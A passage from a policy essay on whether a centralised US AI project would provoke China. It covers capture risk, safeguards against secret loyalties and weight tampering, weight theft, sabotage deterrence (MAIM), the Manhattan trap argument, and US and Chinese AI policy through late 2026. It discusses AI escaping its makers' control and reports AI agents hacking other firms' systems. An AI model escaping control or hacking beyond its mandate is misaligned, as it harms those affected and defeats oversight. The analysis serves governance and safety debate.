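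Some of the restraint would exist without a Chinese centralised project. China already has nuclear weapons and can threaten war without one. Competing Chinese companies could also give their government good models and expert advice. Only the restraint that a centralised project adds to these should be counted as its effect. That could be small if China's companies are already close behind, and large if they have too few chips to keep up separately.

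A balance of power between two governments does not protect the people who live under them. Two captured states could deter each other for decades and leave each other's rulers in power. This may be better than a single world dictatorship, but it is a poor result for a policy that was supposed to produce one project under democratic control.

### What rivalry does to checks at home

Each project also gives the other country's leaders a reason to remove limits on their own power. They can classify more of the work, demand emergency powers and tell critics that an inquiry would help the enemy. Forethought expects the threat of war to encourage rushed deployment of military AI. Warnings about a coup would seem theoretical compared with reports that the other country was arming its robots.

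In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, even a president fails to restrain the people running a centralised AI project. The United States, afraid that China will overtake it, puts all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The president later tries to block a merger that would give one company 60 per cent of the country's AI compute. The council's economic models forecast collapse and a Chinese lead if he blocks it, and his proposal is quietly dropped. The council's AI systems all run on technology from the company that wants the merger. Nobody needs to threaten the president, because he relies on the people he is trying to restrain for information about China.

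Hastings-Woodhouse worries about the same conflict of interest. She would assign intelligence on foreign AI to a body strictly separate from the developers, because they might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify working faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own project less cautious.

The civilian control that Congress imposed on atomic energy in 1946 is encouraging, but the United States had no nuclear rival at the time. It is harder to predict what legislators would do in a close race. Fear of a rival can also improve some checks, because a government worried about foreign agents has a reason to search models for secret loyalties. If rivalry on balance raised each project's chance of capture from 10 to 12 per cent, the chance of at least one capture would rise from 19 to 22.6 per cent.

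### Safeguards and whether they would last

One way to limit a centralised project is to separate training from sales. Forethought suggests a design in which the project would do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The public would get good tools, and the project could not use its monopoly to decide who received them. The project would still have the newest model first, and once AI was speeding up AI research, a few months' lead could be a very large advantage. Every company would also be building on the same model, so a secret loyalty in that model might reach all their customers.

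Another safeguard is to divide authority within the project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give binding powers to a civilian board of technical experts. A supermajority of the board would have to approve risky steps, such as letting a new model work inside the project. One of her precedents is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from the same party. The project would also have its own auditors, and staff could challenge decisions anonymously.

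Her board is meant to judge technical safety and leave strategic decisions to others, and she excludes power concentration from her work. The board could therefore stop a dangerous training run but might have no say if a president used a perfectly reliable model against his opponents. She wants a plan for responding to an attempted power grab inside the project, possibly with an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Military intervention might not help much, though, if the army's weapons ran on the project's AI.

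The coup report's safeguards address more of this problem. Congressional committees, courts and, ideally, allied governments would oversee the project, and its rules would forbid using AI for a party's or an individual's political gain. Different teams would control different stages of development, so that no one could easily insert a loyalty into a model alone. The project would also store a digital fingerprint of each model in several places to reveal any later tampering with the weights.

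Access for outsiders would make these rules easier to enforce. Forethought recommends sharing strategic advice tools widely and giving auditors the AI research tools they need to find secret loyalties. Hacking tools would go first to the people who protect critical systems, and several government bodies would supervise military tools. But Forethought also recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers, and a country with a single project would have only one developer.

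A race would threaten some of these safeguards more than others. Fingerprinting a model or having a second person review code taklittle time and reveals little to a rival, so those measures could well survive. Long pauses use up the project's lead. Outside access gives more people secrets to leak, so it is probably the first safeguard a security service would want to end. Yet outsiders with comparable models are the best replacement for the competitors that the merger removed.

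Companies share good models because they would otherwise lose customers, but a centralised project would share them only because a rule required it to. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring such rules, and say they have seen no convincing answer. The coup report gives two reasons to be a little more hopeful. Some safeguards can't be removed without another party's consent, and some leaders would seize power only if it were easy. Both are reasons to put the safeguards into law before anyone can cite a rival project as an argument against them.

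Even perfect American safeguards would not protect China. The coup report's recommendations are mainly for democracies, and Congress cannot impose a board on a Chinese project. Suppose a dispersed sector in either country has a 4 per cent chance of capture, and safeguards make an American project equally safe. If China responded with a project whose chance was 10 per cent, the chance of at least one capture would be 13.6 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent if both countries had left their companies separate.

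## Theft and sabotage as alternatives to an answering project

A government that sees a rival merge its AI companies could steal the rival's models, or disable the merged project before it succeeds, instead of building a project of its own. Either would shrink the rival's lead and would probably cost less than an answering project. Several writers on strategy think a nuclear-armed state would try one or the other before it let a rival reach superintelligence alone.

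### Stealing the weights

Advocates of a merger expect better protection for model weights to be one of its main benefits. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar agree that a single project would be harder to rob. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, perhaps fewer models to guard, and direct help from the government. But it would also be a bigger prize, so thieves would try harder and might start before the project had finished its defences. If the project grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would.

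Davidson and Hadshar do not know which effect is larger. The answer can depend on the thief, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each serious attempt to steal weights has a 10 per cent chance of success against separate companies and a 4 per cent chance against a merged project. For a criminal group that makes five attempts in either case, the merger cuts the chance of at least one success from 41 to 18 per cent. For a state that would make five attempts on the companies but fifteen on the more valuable project, the merger raises that chance from 41 to 46 per cent. This fits the note's conclusion that a merger is more likely to keep weights away from weaker thieves than from China.

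Strong security has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that cutting a project off from outside networks and watching its staff closely might put off the best researchers. It would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, where a single military attack could do more damage. Even then, a foreign service could bribe, blackmail or persuade an insider, as Soviet intelligence showed during the Manhattan Project.

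Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the debate about attacks on artificial superintelligence (ASI) projects. He notes that a shortage of chips might keep China behind even with stolen models. He also gives the possibility of theft as a reason for China not to attack, because the United States might never gain a decisive advantage if China could obtain each new American model soon after it appeared. Perfect security would remove that reason.

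### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that rivals would resort to sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They think the only state with superintelligence might be able to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that no promise of good behaviour would reassure those rivals. They conclude that a state seeking a monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion".

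They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. This could turn a short lead into dominance, but it could also leave nobody in control of the result, so even the leading state's allies would have reason to be alarmed.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a predicted standoff in which each major power can disable the others' most dangerous AI projects, each knows this, and so none makes a bid for dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to act before a rival gets what it wants, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Under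 MAIM, the attacker need not reveal itself. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement would hold for some years, until states could agree on verifiable limits.

The threatened attacks would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes, to give the other side chances to back down. Under the proposal, governments would also discuss in advance what would provoke them, accept inspections, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation.

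Delaney distinguishes the forecast that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they make the standoff more stable. Someone can accept the forecast and still think the standoff is too dangerous to encourage.

Neither theft nor sabotage depends on centralisation. A private company about to automate its research could alarm Beijing as much as a state project. A merger would still matter, because it looks like a bid for monopoly and may put more of a country's chips and researchers in a few places. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short statement of the MAIM argument, predicts that neither Xi Jinping nor Vladimir Putin would "stand idly by" if an American monopoly were imminent.

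### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions held by advocates of a race, and try to show that these make the race a bad idea. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The advance would have to be sudden, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one or interfere with it, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand all this and act rationally to survive. Without the second assumption, Katzke and Futerman say, neither side would have a reason to race.

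They argue from these assumptions that war is a danger. If China understands what an American superintelligence could do, it will see the project as a threat to its survival. It might attack American data centres or chip factories, gambling that the United States would not answer a limited strike with nuclear weapons. China might not need to attack if it could keep pace by stealing American secrets. The United States could therefore lose its lead if it fails to protect those secrets, but protecting them could provoke an attack.

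They see three ways to avoid this. China might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then, they argue, the United States would have no race with China to win. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. Or China might believe it had a good chance of winning, which would give it less reason to attack, but the race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

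The assumed military advantage makes losing control dangerous, because an AI stronger than the armies of the great powers would threaten its makers if it escaped. A sudden advance would leave little time to develop methods of control, and a race would draw researchers away from that work. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control would be.

They also expect the project to undermine the democracy it is meant to defend, because whoever controlled an AI that could defeat China would have the same superiority over Congress, the courts and the American army. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), their shorter version of the argument in AI Frontiers, adds that even well-meaning leaders could lose that power to a hacker.

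They conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Their numerical example gives a state these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

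### Does the conclusion follow?

With these payoffs, if the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than 1/9, about 11 per cent. Even quite poor inspections could therefore provide enough trust, as Katzke and Futerman say.

Another example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. It would stop only if it put China's chance below 10 per cent, so it would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back, a much stricter requirement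 than 11 per cent.

The two examples differ mainly in how much winning alone is worth. In the table it is worth 2, far less than the 10 each side gets from mutual restraint. If it were worth 12, each side would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the race in roughly those terms: both governments share the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, so both go ahead with a technology they know to be unsafe. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium.

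Katzke and Futerman argue that a race has grave risks, but they do not provide the estimates a government would need to judge whether those risks exceed the risk of losing it. Their example of the United States on the brink leaves out war and the threat to democracy. With a 20 per cent chance that China carried on, stopping would be the better choice if those two risks raised the danger of going ahead from 10 to 25 per cent, but not if they raised it only to 15 per cent.

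Katzke and Futerman also leave a gap when they dismiss the possibility that China has not yet realised what is at stake. The United States might race because it expects China to realise this later and wants to be far ahead by then.

An advocate could instead reject the assumption of a decisive advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal or provide a perfect defence against one. He argues that decoys, isolated computers and other means of delivery would give the defender too many options, and that nobody could test such an attack properly in advance. If he is right, the United States has less to gain from a race and China has less reason to attack.

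But Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that fear of a disarming attack could lead a state to strike first even if no such attack was possible. So Washington could pursue an advantage it considered useful but modest while Beijing took it for a bid to end Chinese independence. The United States would then risk war without expecting the gain that might justify it.

The trap argument is a convincing objection to anyone who expects superintelligence to bring dominance but doesn't account for war, though it is less convincing as proof that both governments would prefer restraint.

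### Would sabotage work?

Critics of MAIM doubt that rivals would notice the danger in time. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that automated research might lead to superintelligence before anyone could respond. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign governments have less information than developers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have automated research taking months to years to reach superintelligence, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that intelligence services spy on rivals' technology anyway. Delaney thinks that very fast progress may take China by surprise, but that the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if progress is slow enough.

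Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could obtain them by threatening to attack. Abecassis points out that this is circular if a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could instead threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets that have nothing to do with AI, but that would be a more aggressive policy than the original.

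An attack would also have to delay the project long enough to matter. The MIRI essay doubts that it would, because developers can return to an earlier version of a model if somebody interferes with its training, and chips spread over many sites are hard to disable. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other, and both projects slowed down but neither stopped, though he admits that the sample is small. *Against Racing to AGI* also expects deterrence to slow progress but not halt it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

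Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a harder objection. A government loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so it might as well continue and hope to survive the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a government would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They explain how the threat might slow a determined government, but not why it would stop one. To stop it, the rival would have to threaten something besides the AI project. Deterrence would then depend on punishment, which Abecassis considers more likely to escalate than threats to make the project fail.

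Analysts also disagree about where the line for an attack would lie. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at fully autonomous AI research, but companies hand research over to AI gradually, so there may be no clear moment when they cross it. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of AI improving AI were arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering relied on coding agents. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threat even though the threshold is vague. But damage to infrastructure such as power grids would be obvious to everyone, whereas a government could easily misjudge its rival's progress in automating research.

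Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily. That line would also forbid far more, including AI development that threatens nobody, and he accepts that it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Finally, the threat of sabotage has to be believable. Rendall and colleagues say leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. But they think a government might take the risk if its rival's AI was plainly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject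 the complaint that such threats are coercive, because they see the pursuit of total dominance as the original aggression.

Wildeford and Delaney were among the critics of mutual sabotage, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In a later review, Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through attacks, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that the whole process slows AI development by at least six months. On his own definitions, though, the chance of a six-month delay is 70 per cent of 60 per cent, or 42 per cent, and the 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down.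 The remaining 17 per cent is the chance that China's attacks cause the delay but the United States does not back down, which may be the most dangerous case.

### Attack or imitate

Whether a rival attacks or imitates probably depends on how well it could compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could neither steal the best models nor disrupt the project by lesser means. China is better placed to build its own project, and Katzke and Futerman argue that a government that thinks it can win is less likely to attack. Combining an American merger with much tighter export controls could therefore make sabotage more attractive to China, because controls that worked might leave it unable to answer with a project of its own.

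A rival could also sabotage the leading project to gain time for an answering project of its own. In the earlier invented example, a Chinese project that saved three months left the American lead at twelve months. Sabotage that delayed the American project by six months would halve that lead. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China raced ahead while attacking American projects, and that a Chinese government worried enough to attack might accept limits on its own work. That seems most likely for open attacks. Covert sabotage would be harder to attribute, and both sides might continue it for years, as in the exercises Abecassis describes.

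The leading state may respond by hiding and hardening its project. Delaney mentions underground data centres and training spread across many sites. *Against Racing to AGI* observes that a rival could threaten a project only with missiles if the project were immune to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the strictest cybersecurity for AI projects, so that rivals can see what is happening and have milder options than a physical strike.

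This advice conflicts with Aschenbrenner's case for a single, heavily secured project. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a project causes panic if rivals cannot inspect it.

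## What the United States and China have done since November 2025

The United States has not built the kind of closed, heavily secured national project that might make a rival panic. In early December 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were still separate companies that trained their own models. The objection to centralising starts with a state merging its leading developers. Because the United States hasn't done this, recent events can't show how China would respond.

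Events since November 2025 allow a narrower test of whether one government's announcements can provoke another to respond. In that time the American government has compared one of its AI programmes to the Manhattan Project, told a task force to keep the country ahead, and tightened its controls on chips. Japan's Fifth Generation project provoked other governments with little more than an announcement, and China has now had a year to react to the American announcements.

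### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), he wrote that the country was in a race for dominance in AI and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". That day's press release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (White House, 2025), named the Apollo programme as the inspiration instead. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were organised very differently, so the White House probably chose them for their prestige and not as a guide to how Genesis should work.

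The order told the Energy Department to build a computing platform for science. The platform would connect the supercomputers at the department's national laboratories to secure cloud computing and the government's scientific datasets. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate routine research. AI would direct some experiments in robotic laboratories. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 suitable problems, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order provided no money, and the work depended on what Congress appropriated.

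Private companies take part as partners. The order required the energy secretary to draw up standard research agreements with them and to set rules for who owns the resulting inventions and how companies' trade secrets are protected. These rules suggest that the government does not intend to absorb the companies. Representatives of 24 technology firms, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, discussed the order with officials on 18 December 2025, according to Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*.

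The department announced its first large set of projects on 22 July 2026, having chosen 278 from more than 5,000 applications. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) ("The United States formally launches the Genesis Mission"), a Chinese commentary on the technology site Huxiu, reports that universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4. It also reports that 342 organisations take part, 157 of them companies.

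About a year after the order, Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge, reported 297 projects across all fifty states and $2.5 billion of computing and technology from partners, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. He counted "more than 70 institutions", far fewer than Huxiu did, but he may have been counting something different. Research teams typically own what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it.

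Huxiu puts the federal commitment at more than $5 billion, roughly half of 1 per cent of the $1 trillion that Gil says the United States spends on research and development a year. Genesis therefore looks much more like DARPA's Strategic Computing programme or Britain's Alvey Programme than the Manhattan Project. The government sets the goals and pays for some of the work, and hundreds of separate organisations do it. Genesis may increase the number of American scientific groups that can use advanced AI.

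A later government could still build a centralised project on Genesis. The order calls for a platform that can support the training of large models, with strict security and careful vetting of users, all of which would be useful to a national AGI project. But the project would also need most of the researchers who now build the best models, and they work for the companies.

### Access to the companies' models

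An executive order of 2 June 2026 brought the government closer to those companies. It led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier AI systems. The administration kept the framework confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

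The same month, Trump signed a memorandum that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology for their missions. This is ordinary procurement on a larger scale. The agencies remain free to buy from several developers, which Forethought recommends to protect against secret loyalties in any one company's models.

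Neither measure merges AI projects, but the confidential framework could still create one of the dangers of a centralised project. If officials see the most capable models before anyone else, on terms the public doesn't know, the executive gains an advantage over Congress, the courts and the press. This advantage is smaller than the one a government would have over the outside world if it owned the only frontier project. Several companies still sell competing models to everyone, and any of them could refuse to join a voluntary scheme.

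After his trip to Asia in November 2026, Trump also said the government would not allow the companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that try, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The ban would concentrate their computing power in one country, though not in one organisation. It could make a later merger easier, because a president could use the Defense Production Act more easily on data centres in Virginia than on those in the Gulf.

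### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign. Their companies run two of the world's largest cloud businesses, so the Accord does not cover all owners of American compute.

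Each company agreed to four layers of checks on its own models.

1. Technical controls monitor what the models can do, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

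The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the Accord's principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to the opposite of a merger, though the companies did promise to meet and agree on standards. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

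The companies met officials again in early December to discuss what to do next. They promised to have the internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, and the White House said the companies wanted the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* ("Who will watch over artificial intelligence?"), an article on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The Accord calls for a committee at each company, while the article describes a single committee that would judge whether the companies were keeping to the agreement. A joint committee would be a small step towards common oversight, though the companies would still train their models separately.

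On 4 October, five days after the signing, Trump announced a second new body, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, help him lead it. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its task is to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States continues to lead in AI.

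According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, and it will not operate as an AI research laboratory. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the Force is to review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and recommend better ways to respond under existing powers. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main manager of risk. The administration can extend the Force or pass its work to a permanent agency.

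Other departments have organised around it. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that on 13 October the attorney general, Todd Blanche, set up a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to represent the Justice Department in its dealings with Clayton's group. So the administration has centralised parts of its AI policy but not AI development.

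| American step | What the government gained | What stayed with the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | A shared platform for science and a say in which problems researchers study | The leading general-purpose models, and the staff who build them |
| Review framework and memorandum, June 2026 | Priority access to new models, and wider military use of commercial AI | Ownership, and the decision whether to take part in reviews |
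| Accord, September 2026 | Public promises of controls and audits | The choice of auditor, and responsibility for fixing problems |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | One group to coordinate federal policy | Research, compute and most of the management of risk |

None of these is a centralised project, but the Force creates a conflict of interest like the one Hastings-Woodhouse wants to avoid by keeping foreign intelligence out of developers' hands. Clayton oversees the agencies that estimate China's progress and also leads the group responsible for staying ahead of China, though he isn't a developer. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". If his agencies found that China was far behind, that would weaken the case for his task force.

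### Whether the state should own the laboratories

Both supporters and opponents of nationalising the AI laboratories can cite the Accord. Supporters can argue that it leaves decisions with companies whose AI agents have already hacked into other firms' systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Nobody can enforce the Accord in court, and it does nothing to slow the race between its signatories.

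Opponents of nationalisation can reply that the government has obtained a lot without owning anything. Officials see new models early, the armed forces can adapt commercial ones, and the companies come when the White House invites them. Maxwell Tabarrok made a similar argument against Aschenbrenner's forecast. Nationalisation would also put the models under the same executive that kept its review framework secret, and it could drive away researchers who don't want to work for the state.

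Events since June favour Tabarrok's side on what governments need for national security. They have done less to settle the question of safety, because seeing a model early does not give officials the power to stop its release. A binding law could give them that power while leaving the companies separate, but Trump has opposed anything that would "stifle" the technology. He therefore seems unlikely to choose nationalisation soon, though a serious accident could change American policy quickly, as Aschenbrenner's comparison with Covid suggests.

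### What China had already started

China had large AI programmes before the Genesis order. A programme that Beijing had planned and funded by November 2025 cannot be a response to Genesis.

In 2017 the Chinese government adopted a plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In February 2022 it approved a national computing network, with eight hubs that would move data processing from the crowded east to western provinces with cheaper land and electricity. In January 2025 it set up a national fund for the AI industry with about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). In March 2025 the state planning agency announced a larger venture fund, which it hoped would attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over twenty years from local governments and private investors. The venture fund was for several technologies, including AI, quantum computing and energy storage.

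In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, to apply the "new whole-nation system" to AI. The phrase refers to the state's practice of concentrating money and institutions on technologies it considers strategic. It can describe anything from a single laboratory to subsidies for an entire industry, so it does not necessarily mean a centralised project. The main AI policy that followed, in August 2025, was "AI Plus", a plan to spread the use of AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. This emphasis on adoption suggests that China may not have been racing to build AGI before anyone else.

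These programmes also leave AI development spread across many organisations. An investment fund buys stakes in several companies. A computing network connects data centres that different organisations own, and may well help smaller developers rent capacity. State-owned enterprises have their own AI programmes, directed by the agency that supervises them, but China's best-known models come from private companies. These include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, as well as smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and they compete with one another for customers and staff.

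The Chinese state has more power over its companies than the American government does. In the summer of 2025, officials discouraged Chinese firms from buying the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The government wanted the firms to depend less on an American supplier, even though the firms wanted more computing power. A government able to do this could probably force a merger faster than Washington could. The episode also suggests that in 2025 Beijing put self-reliance ahead of speed, since turning away usable chips slows AI development.

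None of these programmes is a central Chinese AGI project. China could have a secret one, or early plans for one, but Benjamin Todd's conversations in China and the judgement of Rendall and colleagues also suggest that Beijing was not yet set on a race to superintelligence.

### The gap in chips and money

Estimates from 2025 put the United States far ahead in the resources for training models. Epoch AI identified AI supercomputers around the world and found that about 75 per cent of their computing performance was in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. Its list covered only a minority of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners had reasons not to disclose theirs, so the real gap could have been smaller. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and about $9 billion into Chinese AI. The Chinese figure leaves out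 most state money, but even the new national fund, which will spend $8 billion over several years, is small compared with that $100 billion gap.

US policy is meant to preserve the country's lead in chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*. Without such restrictions, a company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one abroad over the internet. A few days later Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none.

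Trump's advisers disagree about selling American chips to China. According to KJZZ, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours it, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, is more hawkish. Trump himself pointed out the drawback of a ban: "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." Britain reacted to the McMahon Act in much the same way, by building its own bomb. A Chinese chip industry would remove the shortage that now limits what a centralised AI project in China could do, though it would not be such a project itself.

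The shortage also makes a future Chinese merger harder to explain, because a country with few advanced chips has a reason to pool them however the United States organises AI development. If Beijing moved its companies' best chips into one organisation in 2027, the restrictions of November 2026 would explain the move at least as well as the Super Intelligence Force or the Genesis Mission, which Americans might blame. Distinguishing between these explanations would require evidence of what Chinese officials had been discussing at the time.

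### What each side reacted to

The best-known American reaction to China was prompted by a company, DeepSeek, which released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day because investors feared that cheaper Chinese methods would reduce demand for chips. Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry.

After R1, American companies continued to build separately, and the government tried to make building easier. The official website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* features two orders of July 2025, one to speed up permits for data centres and the other to export American chips and models to allies. If rivals tended to answer one another by centralising, the weeks after R1 would have been a likely time for the United States to do it, because the US-China commission had recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme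 to Congress only two months earlier. The Genesis order, which Trump signed ten months after R1, mentions a global race but not China or DeepSeek, and it presents Genesis as a continuation of the administration's existing AI plan.

DeepSeek is an imperfect test, since a private company developed R1, not a centralised Chinese project. It may even have strengthened the argument for leaving American companies alone, because a fairly small firm had done so well. But it shows that the United States can be badly frightened by Chinese progress and respond without merging its AI companies.

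There is less evidence about Chinese reactions to Genesis. The Huxiu commentary, which first appeared on the messaging service WeChat in August 2026, compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project in its headline and opening. It nevertheless explains that the programme is not an attempt to train a bigger chatbot, and asks whether it could give the United States the world's fastest system for scientific discovery. It also mentions scientists' fears that the programme's practice of quickly dropping weak projects could harm long-term research.

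At least one Chinese observer saw the words "Manhattan Project", looked at the list of projects and concluded that the American effort was a science programme. One commentary isn't enough to establish what the party leadership thinks, but it is some evidence of how a rival might interpret an American project. British ministers reacted much more strongly to Japan in 1983, and said openly that they were responding to it.

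The new official vocabulary may cause more confusion. On the day of the Accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The government's website now reads, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." To an American official, this refers to AI in general, including school lessons and data-centre permits, but someone who knows the term's older meaning could read it as a declared bid for dominance. The White House said after a summit in September that Xi and Trump had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, so Chinese leaders presumably know how Trump uses it. Their military planners might still wonder whether he also means it in the older sense.

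Within days, China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the chip restrictions of 16 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two governments could not settle the matter. China had some leverage because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. American manufacturers need all three minerals. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought that China's priority was to stop the spiral of export controls, and that it should negotiate "night and day" and hold off on new controls of its own.

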